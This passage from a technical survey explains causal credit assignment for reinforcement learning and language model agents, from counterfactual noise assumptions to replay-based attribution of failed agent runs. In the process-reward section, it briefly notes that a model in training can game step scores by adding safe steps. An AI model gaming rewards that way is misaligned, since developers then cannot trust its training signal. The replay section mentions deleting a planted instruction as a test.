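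The method also requires overlap, meaning that the policy takes each of the actions being compared at least some of the time. If the support agent always issues a refund after a certain history, the log has no refusals to compare with, however long it is. The expert in the box example never opens the wrong box, so records of that expert would lack overlap even if they included the prize's location.

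Rare actions are almost as big a problem. If the agent refuses in 1% of 1,000 runs with the same history, the logs contain only 10 refusals. If about half of those customers leave, the standard error of the estimated loss rate is about 16 percentage points.

To check for overlap, He and colleagues restored saved histories at 10 points in three runs of a coding agent and had the agent continue four to six times from each. Its next action varied at five of the points, and every run had both points where it varied and points where it didn't. With so few continuations, an action the agent takes 5% of the time would usually not appear, so its next action may not have been completely fixed at the other five points.

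Where the action doesn't vary in the log, some researchers insert a different one, carry it out in the real environment, and let the agent continue with the real result. They warn against making up a plausible tool reply, because that would change the observation as well as the action. Making this substitution is a new experiment rather than an analysis of the log, and it measures the effect of an action the policy may never take.

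### Why later events mislead

Including more history from before the action makes the comparison fairer, but including later events can bias it. Later events can be effects of the action, and selecting runs by them can create a difference even where the action has no effect.

Suppose the agent asks for a photo of the damaged product in a random half of its conversations. Half of the customers will leave and half will stay, whatever the agent does. Those who will leave always demand a manager, and photos also go to a manager. Among the conversations that reach a manager, half of the customers leave when there is a photo. All of them leave when there isn't, because only customers who were leaving anyway reach a manager without a photo. An analyst who looked only at these conversations would wrongly conclude that asking for a photo halves the share of customers who leave.

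Reaching a manager is a collider because both the photo request and the customer's intention to leave affect it. Comparing only runs with the same value of a collider makes its causes correlated, even if they are independent across all runs.

This matters for a popular way of explaining failures, which is to give a language model the whole run and its outcome and ask which step was to blame. He and colleagues tested how much such a judge relies on later events. The agent's task was to find the files that had to change to fix a reported bug. In 70 runs, they asked the same judge model, with the same rubric, to choose the step to blame. The judge saw either the whole run and its outcome or only the first 60% of the run, without the outcome.

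When the judge had access to everything, it blamed a later step in 59 of the 70 runs and the same step in 10. On average, the blamed step moved from 0.214 to 0.751 of the way through the run, a shift of 0.537. Repeating the comparison with three judge models on 23 of the runs gave average shifts of 0.534, 0.435 and 0.394.

The design causes part of this shift, because a judge can't blame a step it can't see. For this reason, He and colleagues had already dropped an earlier design that hid the step singled out by their own causal estimate and everything after it. With that design, the judge's choice would have seemed to move later even if the later steps had no influence on it. The fixed cutoff at 60% is better, but it still keeps the judge from choosing any step in the last 40% of the run. The cutoff probably doesn't explain the whole shift. If a judge always blamed a step at the same relative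 position in whatever it saw, revealing the last 40% would move its choice by at most 0.4 of the run's length.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of seeing later steps from that of knowing the outcome, since the judge gained both at once. It doesn't show that the earlier choices were right, either. If the agent made its real mistake near the end, only the judge that saw the end could find it. He and colleagues had no reliable way to determine which step was responsible in each run, so they claim only that the judge measures something other than a step's causal effect.

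When the judge was given the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed a file that needed changing, compared with 41% of all steps. Among steps of this kind, it tended to choose later ones. These steps are clearly relevant to the task, but the agent might have found the same file without them.

Tracing which tool outputs the agent used later is also an unreliable way to tell which ones influenced it. He et al. give the example of a search that finds nothing, which adds no content for later steps to use but may make the agent give up on the right folder. An agent may also read a long file and then do exactly what it would have done without it.

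### What would have happened in this run?

Later events are legitimate evidence when the question is about one particular run. If a customer complained after a refund, the complaint is evidence about what kind of customer this was, and so about which noise values to keep when working out what would have happened if the agent had refused.

But the policy's randomness lets us estimate only how often customers complain after each action, given the history. In the earlier example, half of customers complain after either action. These rates fit both a model in which switching the action would never change whether a customer complains and one in which it always would.

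They also fit every case in between. There are four kinds of customer: those who always complain, those who never do, those who complain only after a refund, and those who complain only after a refusal. The shares of the four types must add up to 1, which leaves three unknown numbers, as *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) points out for a model of this kind, but the complaint rates after each action provide only two numbers.

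Let $p$ be the complaint rate after a refund, $q$ the rate after a refusal, and $\lambda$ the share of customers who always complain. Then

$$P(\text{switching changes the result}) = p + q - 2\lambda, \qquad \max(0,\, p + q - 1) \le \lambda \le \min(p, q).$$

*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) uses a formula of this form to describe a family of models that agree on every observation and every intervention. If $p$ and $q$ are both $1/2$, $\lambda$ can be anything from $0$ to $1/2$, so the probability can be anything from $1$ to $0$.

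The range is narrower when the action has a large effect. Suppose 90% of customers complain after one reply and 20% after another. Of those who complained after the first reply, between 78% and 89% would not have complained after the second. An analyst can report this range without assuming anything about how the noise works.

More experiments would not further narrow the range of possible counterfactual outcomes. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls the missing information a coupling, a rule for how the same noise affects the outcome under different actions. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) cites the statistician Philip Dawid for the point that claims about this rule are untestable in principle, because nobody can observe the noise under two interventions at once. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) uses the general form of the argument,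 which is that experiments can't determine a counterfactual if two models agree on all experimental results but disagree on that counterfactual.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

To get one number, researchers add an assumption about the coupling. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, assume noise monotonicity. They put the possible outcomes in order and require that a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome, whatever the direct causes $x$:

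$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x, u_1) \le f(x, u_2).$$

In the complaint example, this means each customer has a fixed tendency to complain, and the agent's reply determines how strong that tendency must be to produce a complaint. If the complaint rate is one half after either reply, the same customers complain both times, so switching replies never changes whether a customer complains. If the rate is 90% after the first reply and 20% after the second, everyone who would complain after the second would also complain after the first, which gives 78%, the lower end of the range.

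In the Gumbel-max model, each possible outcome $k$ with probability $p_k$ gets its own noise value $G_k$, and the outcome with the highest total occurs:

$$Y = \arg\max_k\, (\log p_k + G_k).$$

If the noise values are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, each outcome occurs with its probability $p_k$. To answer a counterfactual question, one infers the noise values consistent with the observed outcome, keeps them, and substitutes the probabilities under the other action. The outcome can then change only to one whose probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the observed outcome's.

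This gives the same answers as noise monotonicity when there are two possible outcomes, but the answers can be very different when there are three. Suppose customers are satisfied, complain or leave with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 after a refund, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 after a refusal. One customer complained after a refund. The table gives the probability of each outcome if this customer had been refused instead. The last row uses fresh noise, as Li and colleagues do once the imagined run departs from the real one.

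| Assumption about the noise | Satisfied | Complains | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise monotonicity, ordered from satisfied to leaving | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Independent for each action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The answer to whether the refund kept this customer is "certainly," "probably not" or "as likely as not," depending on the assumption. All three assumptions imply the same probability of each outcome after each action, so no log or trial could show which is right.

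Triantafyllou and colleagues note that a noise-monotonic model can represent any decision process of the kind they study, so the assumption restricts only the counterfactuals, not the behavior one can observe. This is convenient, but it also means that no data could count against the assumption. In one of their examples, from a simulator of sepsis treatment, a clinician follows an AI system's recommendation and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate an 82% probability that a different choice at step 10 would have succeeded. That figure depends on how the assumption links the patient's responses to the two treatments.

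Knowledge of how the system works may still give an analyst reason to prefer one assumption. For example, noise monotonicity may be sensible if a doctor knows that sicker patients do worse under every treatment. Different assumptions can be appropriate for different variables in the same run. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, warn that many assumptions in the field are untestable, and that some could not be tested with any data. One safeguard is to compute the answer under several assumptions and report how much it changes.

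The assumption may also matter less over a long run. He and colleagues note that the further the imagined run departs from the real one, the less the real run helps to predict it. They propose measuring this by predicting the outcome with and without the recorded run. If the two predictions are almost the same, they recommend calling the result an interventional estimate, not a counterfactual one.

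The developers use the Gumbel-max form for the agent's own choices, where the randomness comes from a computer program. If they know the sampling method and save the random numbers, they can compute what the policy would have chosen from a different text with the same draw. They don't have to assume a coupling for the policy, because the sampling code supplies one. They have no such code or saved numbers for the customer's reactions, so any exact claim about what this customer would have done still requires an assumption.

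## How do learning algorithms decide which actions earned a reward?

A training algorithm only has to change the policy so that rewards rise on average over many runs. It doesn't have to establish what one particular customer would have done after a different reply. Because the policy chooses actions partly at random, the algorithm can compare the rewards that follow different actions. But a reward often follows a long series of actions, most of which may have had nothing to do with it. Some algorithms divide the credit by the order of events, while others try to estimate which rewards depend on which actions.

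### The policy gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $J$ the average total reward of a run. The policy gradient, $\nabla_\theta J$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it from runs of the current policy, using

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\,\sum_k R_k\Bigr],$$

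where $R_k$ is the reward that follows the action at step $k$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the change in the weights that makes the action $A_t$ more likely in that state. REINFORCE therefore pushes up the probability of every action in a run, in proportion to the run's total reward. Irrelevant actions get the same push as decisive ones, but over many runs the actions that tend to appear in better runs come out ahead.

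The formula needs no description of the environment, but it assumes that the weights affect a run only through the actions. The predictor in Newcomb's problem violates this assumption if it fills the closed box according to the person's decision rule. An algorithm that used the formula there would leave out this influence and learn to take both boxes.

The sum over $k$ includes rewards the agent received before $A_t$, which $A_t$ cannot have caused. Dropping them leaves the reward-to-go, $\sum_{k \ge t} R_k$, and doesn't change the average gradient. Suppose a support agent issues a refund with probability $p = 0.8$, and a single weight $\theta$ sets this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient term is then $1 - p = 0.2$ after a refund and $-p = -0.8$ after a refusal. If the agent had earned 5 points earlier in the conversation, counting them would add 1 to the estimate in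 the 80% of runs with a refund and subtract 4 in the 20% with a refusal. These contributions average to zero, so the earlier points only add noise.

This use of time order is safe if the recorded times are right. But if a company's software dates each satisfaction score to when the customer opened the ticket, an algorithm that drops rewards dated before an action would drop the scores that the agent's replies earned.

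The rule also excludes very little. As *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out, every action that came before an outcome still gets credit for it.

Subtracting a baseline removes more of the noise. Suppose the customer's final rating is 9 after a refund and 10 after a refusal. Without a baseline, a refund gives an estimate of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which makes refunds more likely even though refusing is better. A refusal gives −0.8 × 10 = −8. The average of −0.16 correctly makes refunds less likely, but the individual estimates have a standard deviation of 3.9. Subtracting the average rating of 9.2 first changes the two estimates to −0.04 and −0.64. Their average is still −0.16, but the standard deviation falls to 0.24.

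Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that earlier rewards do. The usual choice is $V(S_t)$, an estimate of the average reward still to come from that state. The weight on the action is then an estimate of its advantage, the comparison with what the same policy would do on average:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} R_k - V(S_t).$$

### Credit by recency

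An algorithm that uses the reward-to-go has to wait until the run is over. Temporal-difference learning can judge an action sooner. It trains a critic, which is the function $V$, and looks at how the critic's prediction changes from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$ and a critic's prediction of the final rating drops from 9.2 to 8 after the agent's next reply, the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is −1.2, and the algorithm immediately attributes the drop to that reply.

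In the simplest version, each error changes the value only of the state just before it. Li and colleagues show that if the only reward comes at the end of a run of $T$ steps, about $T$ runs have to pass before any credit reaches the first state. Eligibility traces speed this up. Every state has a trace, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and then fades:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[S_t = s], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t(s).$$

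Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the traces fade. Many algorithms assign credit to actions in the same way. They estimate an action's advantage as $\sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^\ell\, \delta_{t+\ell}$, so errors count for less the later they occur after the action.

An action cannot have caused a reward that came before it, but a recent action isn't necessarily a more important cause than an old one. Giving recent actions more weight is therefore only a guess about causation. If the support agent opens the wrong order record, writes ten harmless messages, and then gets a complaint, with $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$ the last message takes the full weight and the wrong lookup only 35% of it. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) calls discounting a heuristic that reinforces past actions according to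 how close in time they are to the reward. Li and colleagues give the example of a student who earned a good grade by studying, although the last thing the student did before seeing the grade was turn over the test.

The guess does less harm if the critic is accurate. With an exact critic, the predicted rating would drop as soon as the agent opened the wrong record, and the later errors would average to zero whatever their weight. But an exact critic must capture how future rewards depend on the current state, which is most of what the algorithm is meant to learn.

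### Estimating dependence in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces recency with an estimate of dependence. The question behind it is how much more likely the agent was to have taken an action, given the state it later reached. The answer is the ratio

$$\frac{p^\pi(A_t = a \mid S_t = s,\; S_{t+k} = s')}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this equals the chance of reaching $s'$ after action $a$, divided by the chance of reaching it from $s$ under the policy as a whole. Suppose the agent refuses half of all refund requests, and 60% of refusals and 20% of refunds reach a manager. Of the cases that reach a manager, 75% began with a refusal, so the ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for refusing and 0.5 for refunding. The algorithm multiplies later rewards by these ratios. It can do this for every available action, including those the agent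 didn't take.

This method can credit actions that didn't matter, because a state may reveal which actions led to it. Suppose an agent opens with "Hello" or "Hi", each with probability 1/2. Every later state that includes the transcript shows which greeting it used, so the probability of that greeting in hindsight is 1. The ratio is therefore 2, and the greeting seems to have contributed to everything that followed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, their simplified version of the method gives the same estimates as REINFORCE. Language model agents come very close to this case, because their state usually includes a transcript of their actions.

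Meulemans and colleagues therefore measure contributions to rewards instead of states. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, starts from the question of whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had acted differently. For an action $a$ in state $s$ and a rewarding outcome $u'$, the contribution coefficient is

$$w(s,a,u') = \frac{p^\pi(A_t = a \mid S_t = s,\; U' = u')}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

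A positive coefficient means that the action makes the outcome more likely than the policy does on average. The greeting gets zero, because knowing that the agent earned the reward tells us nothing about which greeting it used. The estimate of the policy gradient is then

$$\sum_t \Bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\, R_t + \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid S_t) \sum_{k \ge 1} w(S_t, a, U_{t+k})\, R_{t+k}\Bigr].$$

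This gradient estimate is correct on average if the coefficients are the true ones and the description $u'$ of the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward. In practice, the algorithm learns the coefficients by training a network to guess the action from the state and the later outcome, and the network's errors can bias the gradient.

One test of COCOA uses a track where the agent can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples of varying value, and at the end needs the key to open a door to a treasure. If the agent picks up the key half the time, the coefficient between picking up the key and reaching the treasure is 1, and the coefficient between picking up the key and collecting apples is 0. The apples therefore add no noise to the credit for the key. With 100 steps between key and door and exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, while hindsight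 credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned faster than the other methods when networks had to estimate the coefficients. One version, which identifies an outcome only by the size of its reward, did worse when some apples were worth as much as the treasure. A version that learned features of the rewarding object did not have this problem.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses later events to remove the effect of luck. Its question is what would have happened with a different action and everything else the same. It gives the action the credit

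$$G_t - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t, \Phi_t],$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onward and $\Phi_t$ is a learned summary of what happened after the action. The algorithm trains the summary to predict $G_t$ while carrying no information about the action beyond what the state already gives.

A one-step problem from Li and colleagues shows the benefit. A fair coin pays 100 or nothing, and one of two equally likely actions adds 1 to the payment. An ordinary baseline is the average payment, 50.5, so the better action gets a credit of 50.5 or −49.5, depending on the coin. If the summary $\Phi_t$ is the coin's result, the baseline is 100.5 or 0.5, and the better action always gets 0.5. The summary must not reveal the action, because if it were the payment itself, the baseline would always equal the payment and no action would get credit. This condition also distinguishes the method from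 an analysis that selects runs by something the action caused.

According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), both COCOA and counterfactual credit assignment need a learned model to assign credit. The paper instead proposes a test based on counting how often events occur. This test is exact but less general.

Despite their names, neither method computes counterfactuals in the sense of structural causal models, as Li and colleagues note. In the earlier example, half of customers complain after either reply, so COCOA's coefficient for complaints is zero for both replies, even if every complaint depended on which reply the customer received.

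### Skill and luck in two decisions

Li and colleagues compute counterfactuals by replaying a run in a simulator with some of the actions replaced. Their two-branch test, SkillLuck, can be worked through by hand if it has only two decisions. The first action selects the branch, and the policy chooses each action with probability one half. On the skill branch, the right second action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin flip determines whether the reward is 1 or 0.

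The expected reward is 0.5 both before the first action and on either branch, so the first action has an advantage of 0 whichever branch it selects. On the skill branch, the right last action has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. On the luck branch, the last action has an advantage of 0.

For the Shapley value, the baseline is a fresh draw from the same policy. Consider a run that wins on the skill branch. The algorithm works out how much the expected reward falls when it redraws each set of actions:

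- If it redraws only the first action, the run stays on the skill branch half the time and still wins, because the last action stays the same. Otherwise it moves to the luck branch and wins half the time. The expected reward is 0.75, a loss of 0.25.
- If it redraws only the last action, the run wins half the time, a loss of 0.5.
- If it redraws both, the run also wins half the time, a loss of 0.5.

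The first action adds 0.25 to the loss if the algorithm redraws it first and nothing if it redraws it second, so its credit is the mean, 0.125. The last action adds 0.5 if redrawn first and 0.25 if redrawn second, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits sum to 0.5, the difference between the actual reward and the average reward.

The calculation for a lucky win depends on assuming that noise is independent. Li and colleagues keep the observed coin only if the imagined run has the same state and the same action, and flip a new one otherwise. Redrawing the first action therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.25, as before. Redrawing the last action also lowers it by 0.25, because half the time the action changes and the coin is flipped again. Redrawing both lowers it by 0.375, to 0.625. Each action gets a credit of (0.25 + 0.125)/2 = 0.1875. If the coin comes up the other way, each gets −0.1875,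 so each action's credit averages zero.

| Run | Advantage: first, last | Shapley credit: first, last |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 0, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0, −0.5 | −0.125, −0.375 |
| Luck branch, coin pays | 0, 0 | 0.1875, 0.1875 |
| Luck branch, coin doesn't pay | 0, 0 | −0.1875, −0.1875 |

The Shapley value gives the first action more credit for a win on the skill branch than for the average run on the luck branch, as Li and colleagues say it should. But losses on the skill branch cancel the wins, so the first action's average credit is zero on both branches, and so is its advantage. This isn't a flaw in either measure, because the skill branch is no better than the luck branch while the agent chooses its last action at random. Once the agent always makes the right last choice, the advantage of choosing the skill branch rises to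 0.25.

In a single run, the method can still treat luck as skill. The first action gets more credit for a lucky win than for a skilled one, and the last action gets credit for a coin flip that didn't depend on it. If the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent did, the last action would get exactly zero credit and the first would get 0.25. No possible log of the problem could be used to tell whether this assumption about the coin is true. In the longer version that Li and colleagues use for training, the last action doesn't get this misplaced credit, because the luck branch gives its reward near the start of the run.

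The two-decision problem is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' further claim that weighting each action by its own credit gives the same average gradient as weighting it by the total reward. On the skill branch, the last action's credits are ±0.375 and its advantages are ±0.5, so the update has the right direction but only three quarters of the right size. The missing ±0.125 is in the first action's credit, which depends on the last action. An algorithm can safely drop rewards from before an action because the action can't have affected them, but it can't safely drop earlier actions' credits if it computes them after the run, because the action may have changed them.

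### How well the credits train a policy

The training version of SkillLuck has 100 steps, of which only the first and last matter on the skill branch. Li and colleagues count a training run as successful if the policy gives the best action a probability above 0.9, wherever the action matters, for 200 episodes in a row. Without extra noise in the rewards, several older methods matched or beat their method. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method did best, and both REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, failed. They attribute the difference to the shared noise, which cancels when their method compares the real run with an imagined one.

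In another test, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The method succeeded in all 1,000 training runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

A third test, the Combinatorial Lock, requires the right action at every step, while a shortcut offers a smaller reward right away. Every method started with a recording of one perfect run. Only the new method, combined with a scheme for replaying runs with high-credit actions, worked on chains longer than 10 steps. All the older methods had failed by 15 steps. The new method needed fewer episodes but not less simulation in total, because it used 16 imagined runs for every real one.

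These are small artificial problems, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Li and colleagues leave tests on video games and simulated robots to future work. They also say their assumption excludes correlated noise, such as a customer's bad mood that would have affected the reaction to either reply.

### What a learner has to assume

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski argues that a learning algorithm can hardly avoid assuming something about what depends on what. A program that predicts the weather gets the correct answer the next day, so it can use every observation to improve. An agent that acts receives only the reward for the action it took, with no information about what the alternatives would have earned. It may also be unclear which action earned a reward, since a critical action at step 12 may not produce a reward until step 32. On this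 view, the learner needs either a built-in rule or a learned model to match rewards to actions.

In the 1970s, John Holland worked on learning programs made of many small procedures that activated one another. In an early scheme called the bucket brigade, a procedure that earned a reward passed some of it back to the procedure that had activated it. This simple rule could also reward parasites, which were procedures that activated useful ones without contributing anything themselves.

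Even algorithms that researchers call model-free make assumptions of this kind, according to Demski. Many of them divide experience into episodes and assume that a reward depends only on actions in the same episode. The developers of a support agent might treat each conversation as an episode. If a careless refund encourages a customer to return a month later with a bigger false claim, the algorithm would attribute the loss only to actions in the second conversation. Other algorithms assume ergodicity, roughly that the environment keeps returning to the same situations, so the effects of old actions wear off. This assumption fails if the agent deletes a database that has no backup. A critic can work without episodes, but it is a kind of model because it predicts future reward.

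Readers answered that policy gradient methods are a counterexample, since REINFORCE learns without predicting anything. Demski then revised the essay to accept that an algorithm can credit a reward to every earlier action, because the mistakes only add noise and should cancel out over time. This still assumes that future actions are never responsible for past rewards, which Demski grants. It also appears to assume ergodicity, because mistakes can cancel only if the agent repeatedly gets into similar situations. Demski is unsure which assumptions the method needs.

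Commenters then discussed a version of REINFORCE without episodes, in which each reward credits all earlier actions but gives less weight to older ones. Demski first described this fading weight as a fixed and rather bad model of which actions matter. Demski later conceded that an action wrongly blamed on one occasion will be wrongly credited on another, so the weight is better understood as a measure of how much the learner values distant rewards. This seems right about false credit, but averaging over runs can't restore true credit that the weight has removed. With a weight of 0.9 per step, an effect that arrives 100 steps later counts for less than 0.003% of its size, however many runs the algorithm learns from.

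Another suggestion was to rerun a decision without each contributor and see how much worse the result gets, as the Shapley value does. Demski replied that a rerun already requires a model. An agent that learns while acting in the world can't go back and try again. Li and colleagues need a simulator for the same reason.

### Tokens, steps and turns

Developers of language model agents face the problem at a larger scale. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a method for assigning credit. A model's single answer to a mathematical problem runs from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 30,000. An agent that uses tools may take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for software repair, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Often the only reward comes at the end, based on whether the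 attempt succeeded.

A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task $G$ times and compares each attempt $\tau_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j).$$

Every token in the attempt gets this same advantage. If one of four attempts succeeds, all of its tokens get 0.75, and all the tokens in the other three get −0.25. In a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang considers this workable for single answers but not for long runs with tools, and estimates from a rough scaling argument, not a measurement, that with 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse. Zhang also cites experiments in which agents trained with a single reward per run fell into repetitive behavior.

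Some methods give each token its own credit. VinePPO has the model complete the answer several times from a given point and uses the average score as the value of that point. If 6 of 8 completions are correct but the original answer was wrong, whatever the model wrote next gets a credit of −0.75. The method doesn't need a critic, but the computation it requires grows with the length of the answer times the number of completions. RED requires less computation. It estimates each token's contribution from the internal activations of a reward model, a network already trained to score whole answers.

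Assigning credit to larger units takes less computation. SPO divides an answer into segments where the reasoning turns to something new. SCAR calculates a Shapley value for each segment. An exact calculation for 20 segments would require evaluating over a million combinations, so SCAR uses a sample of them.

Process reward models score each step of the reasoning. To create their training data, Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a step many times, and labels the step correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. A model in training can exploit such scores by adding safe steps that raise the total. PURE therefore values a point in the answer by the worst step still to come, so that good steps can't make up for a bad one. SPRO removes a step and measures how much this lowers the chance of a correct answer. The SPRO paper reports that the method makes training 3.4 times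 as efficient as GRPO. Zhang avoids ranking the methods by such figures because the papers' setups differ too much.

Researchers have adapted the older ideas to assign credit to whole turns. ArCHer and AgentPRM train critics with temporal-difference learning, HCAPO uses hindsight, and C3 and CCPO estimate what would have happened without a particular turn.

Zhang shows that one can correctly estimate the average difference between an action and an alternative by restoring the exact situation before the action, then continuing from each under the same conditions. Scores from critics, process reward models and language model judges are only predictions until someone checks them against such continuations. A step can get a high score because it usually appears in good answers, even if leaving it out would change nothing.

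### Credit that trains and credit that explains

Credit that is useful for training can still be a poor explanation of the run it came from. In the coin problem, REINFORCE with an ordinary baseline gives the better action a credit of −49.5 points whenever the coin gives no reward. The coin's effect averages out over thousands of runs, and the agent learns to take the better action. But someone who reads the credit for a single run with no reward will conclude that the action was a serious mistake.

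Training results can't show which credits are right for a single run, either. In the rating example, a refund had a credit of 9 without a baseline and −0.2 with one. The two credits have opposite signs, yet both lead to the same average gradient. Fast learning shows that an algorithm's credits contain little noise and point in the right direction on average, but many different assignments of credit to individual runs have the same average.

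The purpose of training also determines which comparison to make, because the algorithm looks for small improvements to the current policy. But a customer who asks why the company paid out the money wants a comparison with a policy that would have refused.

The two purposes also require different amounts of computation. Running 8 continuations from a given point estimates a success rate with a standard error of up to 0.18. That is precise enough for training, because the errors average out over many updates, but not for explaining one disputed refund. An analyst has only a few decisions to examine, so they could run 400 continuations from each, which would reduce the standard error to 0.025 or less.

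## Which step or input decided the outcome of a run?

An analyst can try to explain a wrongful refund through attribution by replay, which means returning to each step of the saved run, letting the agent decide again many times, and counting how often the refund still goes through. The analyst can test inputs in the same way, by changing what an agent reads or what a robot sees and checking whether the result changes.

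### Replaying a run from one step

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, restores the exact text the agent had before step $k$ and draws a new action from the same model. The agent then continues to the end of the run. After $K$ continuations, the estimated effect of the step is

$$\hat e_k = y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_k^{(i)},$$

where $y$ is the recorded outcome, scored 1 for a wrongful refund and 0 otherwise, and $y_k^{(i)}$ is the outcome of continuation $i$. If 40 of 100 continuations still end in the refund, the effect is 0.6. The tool also gives a confidence interval for each effect.

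Redrawing the action is one of five interventions the tool offers:

- redraw the action from the same policy
- force a particular action, such as a refusal
- replace a tool's reply, for example with an order record that shows a different date
- edit the history the agent reads, for example by deleting a planted instruction
- swap the model from that step onward

Redrawing leaves the policy and its inputs unchanged, so Shah calls it the "null intervention". It measures how much the outcome depended on chance in that one draw. Deleting the planted instruction tests the effect of the input, and swapping the model tests the effect of the policy.

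All of this requires restoring the original situation accurately. A hosted model can give different outputs for the same text even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, because the rounding in its arithmetic depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Shah therefore reports how often the model repeats the recorded action on replay. A local model with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, repeated it exactly. He et al. point out that the message telling the agent to resume must be identical in every continuation, because the agent reads it too. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats accurate restoration as a separate problem and studies which restored situations are faithful enough to analyze.

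### Why a harmless early step seems to matter

A run might have three steps: the agent greets the customer, decides to issue a refund, and calls the refund tool. The policy chooses a refund 40% of the time at the decision step, and the tool call always follows that choice. If the analyst redraws the decision, 40% of continuations end in a refund, so the effect is 0.6. Redrawing the greeting also gives an effect of 0.6, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Redrawing the tool call gives an effect of 0.

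Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this run, that step is the decision. Another draw could still have prevented the refund up to that step, but the refund was certain afterward. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step model in which only the middle step mattered. The tool selected the middle step and found no significant effect after it.

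The step the rule selects can depend on how many continuations the analyst runs. Suppose the agent changes its mind at the tool call 3% of the time. With 50 continuations, only one or two would usually end without a refund, and the interval for the effect would include zero. With 1,000 continuations, about 30 would end without one, the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would select the tool call instead of the decision. An analyst can prevent this by ignoring effects below some minimum size.

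The rule also finds the last chance to avoid a failure, which may not be where the failure began. If the agent reviews its refunds before sending them and catches 40% of the wrongful ones, then when a wrongful refund is sent, the rule will select the review that missed it, regardless of what led the agent to propose the refund.

The analyst can also add a control for the greeting by keeping the original, letting the agent continue from there, and comparing the results with those from a new greeting. Both sets of continuations end in a refund 40% of the time, so the greeting has no effect. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses such controls, which it calls placebos, to score diagnoses of failed runs. A diagnosis consists of a step and a replacement action, and its score depends on how the replacement changes the outcome on replay. If the replacement leads to success 45% of the time and the original action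 does so 35% of the time on replay, the replacement deserves credit for only the difference of 10 percentage points.

He and colleagues build the same comparison into their definition of a step's contribution. Let $v_t$ be the expected outcome given everything up to and including step $t$. The contribution of the step is

$$\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}.$$

In the three-step run, the chance of a refund is 40% at the start, 40% after the greeting, and 100% after the decision. The steps therefore contribute 0, 0.6 and 0, which sum to the difference between the actual outcome (1) and the outcome expected at the start (0.4).

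He and colleagues also split each contribution into a part for the action and a part for the tool's reply. If the agent sensibly looks up an order and the database returns the wrong one, the chance of a wrongful refund rises only when the reply arrives. The developers should then repair the database rather than the policy.

### When a failure takes two lapses

The earlier refund is a harder case. It required two lapses, because the agent had to overlook the expired return period and later skip the manager's approval. Suppose that when the agent decides again, each lapse has a probability of 0.3, whether or not the other occurs.

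If the agent redoes both decisions, the refund goes out with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two lapses together therefore raised the probability by 0.91. Keeping one lapse and redrawing the other gives a probability of 0.3. To find the Shapley value, one starts with both decisions redrawn and restores the actual lapses one at a time. The lapse restored first adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the other adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. Averaging over the two orders gives each lapse

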